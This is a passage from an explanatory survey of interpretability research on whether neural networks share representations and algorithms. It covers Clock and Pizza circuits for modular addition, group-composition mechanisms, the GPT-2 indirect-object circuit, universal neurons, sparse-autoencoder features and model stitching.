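Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued with newer language models. It did not continue on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' agreement with the vision model worse than the newer models' average agreement would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting text. They kept the vision model fixed, so better vision models might still raise the agreement.

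*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that a correlation between embeddings doesn't establish what either network represents. It suggests looking at how a network uses its representations to perform tasks, which similarity scores don't measure.

### How much shared performance can support

The case for convergence is strongest for networks trained on the same kind of data. These networks agree on fine details as well as broad categories, though scores of 0.35 to 0.62 still leave a lot of disagreement. For networks trained on text and networks trained on images, the evidence supports little beyond shared broad categories. In both cases, good performance on many tasks is a reason to expect some similarity between two networks, but we can't infer from it how similar they are, and someone grading a similarity measure needs to know that.

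The argument applies to mechanisms only through the proof by Yamins and Nayebi, which covers only networks with no redundant neurons. It is also hard to test on broad tasks, where the contravariance principle predicts few solutions, because nobody yet knows the mechanisms well enough to count them. Researchers can work out complete mechanisms mainly in small networks on simple tasks, where the principle predicts many solutions.

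## One task, several algorithms: the dispute over modular addition

Modular addition is the small task that researchers have analyzed most thoroughly. A network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and must give the remainder of a + b after division by n. With n = 12 this is clock arithmetic, in which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Many experiments use the prime n = 59, so researchers can test all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and most of the networks discussed here get every one right. Their answers therefore can't distinguish them, and since 2023 research groups have disagreed about whether they share one algorithm or use several.

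### The Clock

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 comes after 2. It learns a vector for each number, and in many trained networks these vectors lie on a circle. The number t goes to the point

(cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/n

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With n = 12 and k = 1, each number sits 30° further around the circle than the one before, as on a clock face. With k = 5, the step is 150°, so consecutive numbers are far apart.

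On a circle, adding numbers modulo n means adding angles, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network has coordinates to work with instead of angles, so it needs two trigonometric identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It can then score each candidate answer c with

cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

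This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. For 10 + 3 with n = 12 and k = 1, the angles 300° and 90° add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, so the answer 1 scores highest. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score almost as high, at cos 30°, or 0.87. A second circle with k = 5 gives those neighbours cos 150°, or −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours.

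In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this procedure, which later researchers named the Clock, in a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the pairs. It soon fitted those, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the rest, a delay that researchers call grokking. The network relied almost entirely on five frequencies. The sum of cos w(a + b − c) over these five explained 95% of the variance in its 1.4 million scores. Deleting these frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

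### The Pizza

The Clock needs products such as cos wa · cos wb. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position draws on the others, can compute such products, but a ReLU layer has no step that multiplies its inputs together. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers with attention fixed at a constant value and found that these models used another procedure, which it named the Pizza.

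The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference, and its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. The table shows five pairs whose answer is 4, for n = 12 and k = 1.

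| Pair | Gap between a and b | Direction of the midpoint | Clock's score for 4 | Pizza's score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 60° | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 60° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 + 10 | 4 | 240° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 + 11 | 6 | none | 1 | 0 |

The midpoints of 0 + 4 and 6 + 10 lie on opposite sides of the centre, so the network has to treat opposite directions as the same. Doubling the angle does this, since twice 60° and twice 240° both come to 120°, the position of 4. ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. In one trained network, Zhong and colleagues found 44 neurons sharing this work for a single circle. The resulting score is

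|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

The Pizza algorithm fails when a and b lie opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers, but all three pairs have their midpoint at the centre. A prime n has no exactly opposite pairs, but with n = 59 and k = 1, two numbers 29 apart produce less than 3% of the full signal. Networks compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With the three main circles it reached 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles scored 100%.

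### Sorting networks by algorithm

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to sort networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in a's vector and in b's vector. In a Pizza, only the sum of the vectors matters, so the two responses are identical and the measure is 100%. Distance irrelevance takes the network's score for the correct answer to each pair and divides the typical spread among pairs with the same a − b by the spread over all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as it does in a Pizza.

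The example Pizza network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. The example Clock, a standard transformer, had 33.36% and 0.85. In an exact Clock, the similarity of the two responses for a pair (a, b) is cos w(a − b), which averages 0 over all pairs, so the standard transformer is about a third of the way from an exact Clock to a Pizza on gradient symmetricity. An exact Clock would also give every correct answer the same score, which makes its distance irrelevance zero divided by zero. In a trained Clock, distance irrelevance can therefore only describe departures from the exact algorithm.

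To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share, probably because extra width improves ReLU layers more than attention. After several tries, the researchers also obtained a Pizza with fully ordinary attention at a width of 1,024. All of these networks answered every validation item correctly, so a modest design change altered the apparent algorithm but not the answers.

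Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fitted neither description. Among the transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed the test for circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including theirs. The test's cutoff was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have had nearly circular embeddings. But a claim of universality based only on networks with clean circles leaves out many that solve the task equally well.

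### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if n is a product of numbers with no common factors, an integer's remainders after division by those numbers determine its remainder modulo n.

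The answer to 7 + 10 modulo 12, where 12 = 3 × 4, can be found from the remainders of 17 when divided by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing by 4 leaves 1, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9. Only 5 is in both sets. Such sets of evenly spaced numbers are called cosets, and circles can represent them. With n = 12 and k = 4, numbers that are 3 apart land on the same point, so the circle shows the remainder modulo 3. The circle with k = 3 shows the remainder modulo 4.

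When n is prime, each number has its own point on every circle, but some of these points lie close together. One of the Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues, with n = 59, had a circle of frequency 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, adding 7 to a number moves it twice round that circle and then about 6° further. The numbers 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34 therefore lie within an arc of about 24°, and a neuron that responds to 20 will respond to the other four almost as strongly. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each circle narrows the answer to a fuzzy set of candidates, and only the right answer lies at the centre of the set on every circle.

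They also prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 59, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by 10% of its own score. For n = 5,900, eight frequencies are enough.

The experiments covered three designs with one to four layers: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and plain networks without attention. The input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left the accuracy unchanged. In all three designs, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n. With n = 66, the networks also tended to use frequencies that share a factor with n and so produce exact cosets.

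The theorem that neurons respond to approximate cosets is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than it seems. McCracken and colleagues point out that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies it, and they say the proof is simple because of how they define an approximate coset. Their definition also allows an approximate coset to be any size, up to the whole set of numbers. The evidence for a shared algorithm therefore comes from two real regularities that might not have appeared, the wave shape of the neurons and the small number of frequencies the networks use.

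### Discs and tori

In December 2025, largely the same team compared the networks' geometry. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the same wave-shaped neurons. Before ReLU, each neuron in the first layer has the value

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ set which values of a and b excite it most. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the value can be rewritten as

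(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

The values of all neurons with this frequency then depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the layer's activations form a disc. If the phases are independent, the activations depend on four numbers, the coordinates of a on one circle and of b on another, and they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

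Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Pizza and a Clock network released by Zhong and colleagues. They took a group of neurons with the same frequency from each and found the directions along which the activations varied most. In both networks, two directions explained over 99% of the variance, and the activations formed a disc. A plain network that adds a's and b's vectors before its first layer gave the same result. In a network that receives the two vectors concatenated, four directions each explained about 25% of the variance, and the activations formed a torus.

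They also trained 703 networks of each design. The neurons of both kinds of transformer responded most strongly when a was close to b, while the peak responses in the concatenating network were spread widely over all pairs. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally, and that modular addition is no longer a counterexample to universality.

The released networks are the strongest part of this evidence because Zhong and colleagues trained the Clock network themselves. But the conclusion goes a little too far. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the two kinds of transformer as very close under all metrics, yet in their own statistical comparison they class the difference in gradient symmetricity as extremely strong. They also report that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention respond directly to a + b, as a Clock requires. This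 fits the original Clock example's symmetricity of 33%, which is far from that of a pure Pizza. The standard transformer seems to be mostly a Pizza with a small Clock-like part.

### Whether the torus is a different algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus, since adding the coordinates of the two circles turns the torus into the disc. In their view, all the networks compute the same map from the torus to the circle, but in different ways.

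A calculation supports them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a single layer of wave-shaped ReLU neurons with independent phases solves modular addition with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer grows. It uses outgoing weights of cos(wc + φ + ψ). With these weights, the average contribution of a neuron to the score of answer c is

- equal phases: 2/(3π) · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)
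- independent phases: 4/(3π²) · cos w(a + b − c)

The first expression is the Pizza's score and the second is the Clock's, each times a constant. A network can thus produce the Clock's pattern of scores just by varying the phases, without multiplying anything. With equal phases, the strength is 0.212 for equal numbers and 0 for opposite ones, which are every neuron's blind spot. Unequal phases move a neuron's blind spot to pairs with some other gap. Independent phases spread the blind spots evenly, so every pair gets the average strength, about 0.135. A torus network is in effect a collection of Pizzas with different blind spots, so some respond to the pairs that others miss.

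The two kinds of network still differ in ways that affect whether findings transfer between them. If a researcher removes all but one circle, a disc network will fail on pairs that are nearly opposite, but a wide torus network will not. In a torus layer, a researcher could also copy a's two coordinates from another run, leave b's alone and expect the answer to change accordingly. A disc layer has no separate coordinates for a, because a and b have already merged into one point. An algorithm that keeps a and b apart until the ReLU step is therefore a causal abstraction of the torus network but not of the disc network. In terms of the corkscrew example, this looks more like the difference between a winged and a waiter's corkscrew, which work differently, than between two colours of the same corkscrew.

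The difference depends on whether the network's inputs are added or concatenated. Zhong and colleagues had already seen signs of this, since their plain networks with concatenated inputs had much higher distance irrelevance than those with added inputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained with many different learning rules all use the same circle-based algorithm and never the Pizza. But those networks receive concatenated inputs, for which a torus is the expected result. The finding shows that the learning rule doesn't change the algorithm in that design, but it is weak evidence about networks that add their inputs.

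### Which of Marr's levels

McCracken and colleagues describe their shared algorithm as a solution at Marr's computational level, which seems to be a mistake. Every correct network solves the same problem, so all of them match at that level, including one that has memorised all 3,481 sums. The memorising network does not follow the steps of the shared algorithm, which are to put the numbers on a few circles, score the answers on each and add the scores. McCracken and colleagues also compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and this comparison places it at the algorithmic level. If the algorithm belonged at the computational level, correct answers alone would establish that two networks share it.

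| Level | Description | Networks that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Give the remainder of a + b | All correct networks, including one that memorised the table |
| Algorithmic, coarse | Score the answers on a few circles and add the scores | Clock, Pizza and torus networks |
| Algorithmic, fine | Merge a and b before the ReLU step, or keep them apart | Mostly networks that receive their inputs in the same way |
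| Implementational | Use particular frequencies, wave shapes and numbers of neurons | Few, since these vary between training runs |

Differences in the last row can be large. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised networks, built from smooth waves, square waves or a mixture, all reach perfect accuracy as their width grows. Sager and colleagues changed how many neurons take part. In their standard networks, neurons that received weak training signals ended up nearly unused, and the first layer of 256 neurons worked as if it had 154 equally active ones. When they gave every neuron a training signal of equal size, that figure rose to 254. Test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%, and the algorithm stayed the same.

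The networks with evenly spread circuits coped better when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. Those with small circuits went on to learn subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting their unused neurons. Someone who knows that two networks share the algorithm can therefore predict their answers and much of their geometry, but not how they will respond to damage or further training.

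### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a similar dispute about a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation of five items is one of the 120 ways to reorder them. Given two permutations, the network has to find the single one that has the same effect as applying them in order. Both this task and modular addition work on elements of a group, a set whose elements combine by a rule that can always be undone.

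Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm that applies to every finite group. The network looks up a matrix for each input, such that multiplying the matrices matches combining the inputs, and multiplies the two. It then scores each candidate answer by how nearly the product cancels that candidate's inverse matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which makes the Clock a special case. In a network trained on permutations of five items, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Deleting the parts the algorithm uses ruined performance, while deleting the rest did no harm. The families varied between random seeds, which they counted as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

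In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated that setup but described the networks quite differently. They found that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one). One neuron, for example, tests whether the combined permutation puts item 5 first. The left and right inputs each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two contributions cancel exactly when item 5 comes first in the result. The results of 25 such tests, one for each pairing of item and position, identify any permutation of five items. Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, and concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in such a well-understood setting.

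Both descriptions turned out to be partly right. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues simply shuffle a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For permutations of five items, one such set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. A neuron whose output depends only on where one of these vectors lands can take only five values. All the permutations that send the vector to the same place give the same value, and they form a coset, so the matrices explain why the cosets appear.

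In the dispute over addition, the networks with discs and those with tori have different internals. Chughtai's team and Stander's team, by contrast, disagreed about networks of the same design trained in the same way, and each supported its account with interventions. An intervention that fits one description of a mechanism doesn't rule out another, so two teams could report different mechanisms for two networks that work alike.

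McCracken and colleagues treat the coset finding as a refutation of the matrix algorithm, and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Calling it a refutation is too strong, given Wu and colleagues' findings. The conjecture is open, since McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the matrix and coset accounts as unified, though Wu and colleagues call their own work only a step towards that. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends to arbitrary finite groups the question of whether networks discover these matrices.

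Wu and colleagues also compare rival explanations by turning each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without trying every input. A good explanation should allow a high guarantee with less computation than checking all 14,400 input pairs. The program based on their own explanation ran three times faster than the full check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five items. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks the guarantee was weaker, which may mean that those networks work somewhat differently or that the method of proof is too loose.

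## Shared and differing circuits in language models

Researchers have worked out the complete algorithm of networks that add numbers as on a clock, but not of any language model. In a language model, they can instead choose one narrow behaviour, find the parts that produce it, and look for the same parts in other models.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit of this kind completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. The model scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

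GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from earlier words to a later one, and researchers say it "attends" to the words it takes the most information from. The circuit has three main steps.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads, which usually continue repeated patterns, supply the same information by another route.
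2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last word, copy whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they copy "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, a method related to the interchange intervention. They took one head's activations from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted them only along the path to a chosen later part of the model. They measured how much this reduced the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John", so the method identifies causal roles.

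The circuit contains 26 attention heads. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced with their averages, the model kept 87% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. The account is still incomplete. Removing all the name-mover heads reduced the lead by only 5%, because normally idle backup heads took over the copying. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

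The circuit rules out whichever name is repeated, while a person would rule out the name of whoever gives the drink. The two rules agree on every ordinary sentence of this type, so Wang and colleagues wrote passages where the rules differ by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. With both names repeated, GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

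### GPT-2 and Pythia

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching on GPT-2 medium, a larger model that gets every sentence right. They found the same three steps and the same kinds of heads. The clearest difference was in the negative mover heads, which lower the score of any name they attend to. In GPT-2 small, two such heads attend mostly to the right name and so lower its score. In GPT-2 medium, one such head attends to the repeated name instead and contributes more to the right answer than any other head.

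Merullo and colleagues then used the indirect-object circuit to predict something new. They gave GPT-2 medium a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads in its circuit for this task, 25 also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. That overlap is large compared with the model's circuit for comparing years, where only 3 of 18 components belonged to the indirect-object circuit. In the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours.

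The researchers forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise alone is weak evidence because the intervention uses knowledge of the answer. The mover heads provide better evidence because they changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Someone who had studied only GPT-2 small could have predicted these changes, and universality is useful because it allows such predictions across models.

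Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, also compared causal roles, using Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share their training data. They traced the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model. Then, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, they measured how much of the effect at each of the three steps came from the expected kinds of heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed stable for the rest of training, which ran to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

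The individual heads were less stable. In the smallest of these models, one name-mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion, when other heads replaced it. Comparing this model head by head at two points in its training would therefore show a difference, although it solved the task in the same three steps throughout. Larger models also tended to use more heads for the same task.

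| Step | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Duplicate-token and induction heads | The same | The same, but no duplicate-token heads at 160 million parameters |
| Turn attention away from it | S-inhibition heads | The same | The same |
| Copy the other name | Name-mover heads | The same | The same |
| Lower a name's score | The right name, which hurts | The repeated name, which helps | The repeated name, which helps |

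Sun and Toneva describe Pythia's circuit as different from GPT-2's. Their congruity score for shared procedures averages 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But the circuit studies support a smaller difference than this suggests. All the models follow the same three steps, and GPT-2 medium's use of heads that lower a name's score is closer to Pythia's than to GPT-2 small's.

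The evidence for the shared algorithm also has gaps. Where the classified heads account for just over 50% of a step's effect, nearly half comes from heads that nobody has classified. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that a single family of models with the same architecture and training set may be unusually uniform.

### Two procedures for tracking a permutation

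Some language models learn different procedures for the same task, even when they differ only in the order of their training examples. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters, to follow 100 successive reorderings of three or five objects and give the resulting order after each one.

One procedure, called associative, combines neighbouring reorderings in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This works because (ab)(cd) gives the same result as applying a, b, c and d one at a time. The number of reorderings covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100.

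The parity-associative procedure first computes the parity of the whole sequence of reorderings. Any reordering can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same however the swaps are chosen. The parity of the sequence depends only on how many of its reorderings are odd, so a transformer can compute it in a few layers. Three objects have six possible orders, three even and three odd, so knowing the parity rules out half of them. The model then finds the right order among the remaining three with a doubling procedure like the associative one.

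To tell the procedures apart, Li and colleagues changed the first reordering in a sequence, restored the original activations at the first few positions in one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. In the associative procedure, the number of positions that must be restored doubles with each layer. With eight reorderings, for example, information about the first one starts at position 1 and reaches positions 2, 4 and 8 after one, two and three layers. In the parity-associative procedure, this holds only if the change preserved the parity. Otherwise, the wrong parity has already reached the last position, and restoring earlier positions doesn't correct it.

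They also used linear classifiers on each layer's activations, and tested the models' answers on longer sequences.

| Test | What it compares | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring activations | Causal roles | The stretch to restore doubles with each layer | The same, unless the parity changed |
| Reading out the parity | Activations | Possible only in the last layer, if at all | Possible from early layers |
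| Longer sequences | Outputs | Parity and order fail at the same length | Order fails first, parity later |

The tests on causal roles and activations always agree on which group a model belongs to. Li and colleagues caution that a model using a procedure must pass these tests, but that passing them doesn't prove the model uses it, and that the real mechanisms are probably messier. The two procedures are also alike at a coarse level, since both combine results by doubling.

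Both kinds of model were accurate on new sequences up to about the length they had trained on and then failed abruptly, though the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The models' outputs therefore distinguish the two procedures, but only on sequences longer than those in training, and only if one checks parity separately from the full order. Li and colleagues could already sort models by this test after 10,000 training steps.

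Model size had little effect on which procedure a model learned, and both procedures still appeared when the task was made harder by using five objects instead of three. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative procedure, while those without pretraining tended to learn the parity-associative one. Training the pretrained Pythia models on parity first consistently switched them to the parity-associative procedure. Earlier training can therefore determine which procedure a model uses, even when two models have the same architecture and do equally well on the training task.

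### Neurons that recur

Universality can also concern single neurons, not just circuits. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ran five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small on 5 million tokens of text and compared their neurons' activations. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons, and called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

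By this standard, 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. More than 80% of universal neurons, and more than 90% of those in the last two layers, were still universal at the next checkpoint.

Nandan and colleagues also switched off the universal neurons, which changed the models' predictions substantially. This shows that the neurons matter within each model, but not that matched neurons do the same job in both. Showing that would require comparing their causal roles, because correlation alone can't settle it, as Olah and colleagues pointed out. Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the other neurons changed the predictions only minimally. This result is hard to accept without replication, because it implies that about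 94% of the neurons barely matter.

### Features up to a rotation

If only one neuron in twenty has a close counterpart, the rest of what the networks share may lie in combinations of neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* tests this on nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is supposed to be a feature.

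A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia worked very badly on another copy trained from a different random seed. In most layers, it reconstructed the activations worse than guessing their average would. After the second copy's activations were rotated to fit the first's as closely as possible, using a single batch of text, the same autoencoder recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, so nothing about the original axes seems to carry over between seeds.

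This recovery compares activations and is weaker evidence for shared features than it appears. In a smaller model, the same paper fed the autoencoder random noise with the same average and the same correlations between neurons as the real activations. The autoencoder recovered 94% to 98% of the variance of the noise, almost as much as the roughly 98% to 99% it recovered from another seed's activations after rotation. Good reconstruction therefore shows mainly that the rotation lines up the directions of greatest variation. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same words in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, so the features match only partly.

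Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Autoencoders trained separately on different copies had dictionaries that matched without any rotation, with an average cosine of more than 0.9 between a feature and its best match. Under a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 directions should have a cosine below 0.2. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their dictionaries changed little in training, in which case the match would not be evidence about the networks.

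Copies of the smaller model, which checks sequences of brackets, gave almost identical outputs, and their activations agreed nearly as well after a rotation. The causal roles of their parts matched less well. After the copies were aligned by reordering, rescaling and rotating their parts, the effect of disabling a part in one copy only partly predicted the effect of disabling the matching part in another, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. These correlations rest on just ten parts, and a better alignment might raise them. The paper's claim that separately trained copies "compute the same function" is also too strong for Pythia, where van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between the answers of models trained from different seeds.

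### Different dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only a sparse autoencoder's random seed changes the features it finds. The autoencoders were trained on activations from the same network, so neither the network's outputs nor its causal structure can explain the difference. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failure modes of the method.

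Autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. Suppose a layer has one direction for French, one for poems and one for recipes, and the texts are plain French, poems, recipes, French poems and French recipes, all equally common. An autoencoder with room for four features could learn the three basic directions plus either French poems or French recipes. Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly, and both use six feature activations in total across the five kinds of text, so training does not favour either. Someone who compared the dictionaries could conclude that one network has a feature for French poems and another lacks it, even though both dictionaries describe the same network.

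Researchers who find different features in two networks need to know how much two autoencoders differ on a single network. Applying one autoencoder to both networks removes this source of difference. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* does this in its tests of reconstruction and of when features are active. The result still depends on which autoencoder the researchers use, because features missing from its dictionary can't be compared.

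## Joining layers of two networks as a test

Model stitching compares two networks' internals without first finding their circuits or features. It runs an input through the first layers of one network, passes the activations to the last layers of another, and checks how often the combined network answers correctly. Proponents read high accuracy as evidence that the two networks have compatible representations, so the method uses outputs to judge internals.

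### How a join works

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) turned it into a general test of similarity. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train networks A and B separately and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the first i layers of A and every layer of B after layer i.
3. Put a small new layer between them and train only that layer, usually on the task that both networks already perform.
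4. Subtract B's test error from the joined network's. The difference is the stitching penalty.

The connecting layer is necessary because the order and scale of neurons are arbitrary, so even a reordered copy of B would fail if plugged in directly. The layer also has to be weak, or it could learn the task itself. Researchers normally use a linear map plus a constant, and in image networks they apply the same map at every position. As a check, Bansal and colleagues replaced A with an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

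We can join the XOR networks by hand. Network A's hidden neurons compute OR and AND, and network B's output neuron adds its two hidden activations. A connecting layer can send OR − AND to B's first hidden position and 0 to its second, so that the sum is the XOR of the inputs. Joining B's hidden layer to A's output neuron also works without errors, so the penalty is zero in both directions even though the two networks compute XOR by different steps.

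### The evidence for compatible layers

Bansal and colleagues tested whether successful networks are all alike, which they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, or each different. Their results favour the first. On CIFAR-10, networks that differed only in their random seeds could be joined at any layer with a loss of at most about 3 percentage points in accuracy. This held for several designs, including a vision transformer.

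On ImageNet, joining networks that had learned their features without labels to one trained with labels lowered accuracy by up to 5 points. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy never fell by more than 3 points, though the similarity score CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Someone relying on CKA would have concluded that some of these layers were quite different.

Joining layers can also improve a network. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images reduced the error of a network trained on 10,000 when joined to its later layers. Early layers from wider networks, or from later in training, had a similar effect. CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot show that one representation is better than another. Adding 1,000 random, useless neurons to a layer also lowers the CKA score, whereas a connecting layer can filter them out.

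These results are strong evidence against the extreme form of the snowflake scenario. If each network represented information in a form that no linear map could convert for use by another network, the joins would have failed.

### Joins between mismatched depths

Bansal and colleagues mostly joined layers at the same depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers at every combination of depths. They trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested all 256 ordered pairs, including each network with itself. They expected each layer to match one or two layers at a similar depth in the other network.

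A layer of one network could be joined to almost any layer at an earlier relative depth in the other. These joined networks were near 90% accurate, about as accurate as an intact network. Activations from three quarters of the way through A could therefore enter B a quarter of the way through, and B's layers would process them a second time with little loss of accuracy. Joining early layers to late ones gave lower accuracy.

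Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. Late layers may still contain enough information to identify the class, so the connecting layer only has to pass the class on. Or the connecting layer may "hack" B by producing activations unlike any B normally receives but that still lead to the right answer. They tried to test the second explanation by measuring how far the joined activations were from B's usual ones. The distance was typically larger than for a connecting layer trained to copy B's activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

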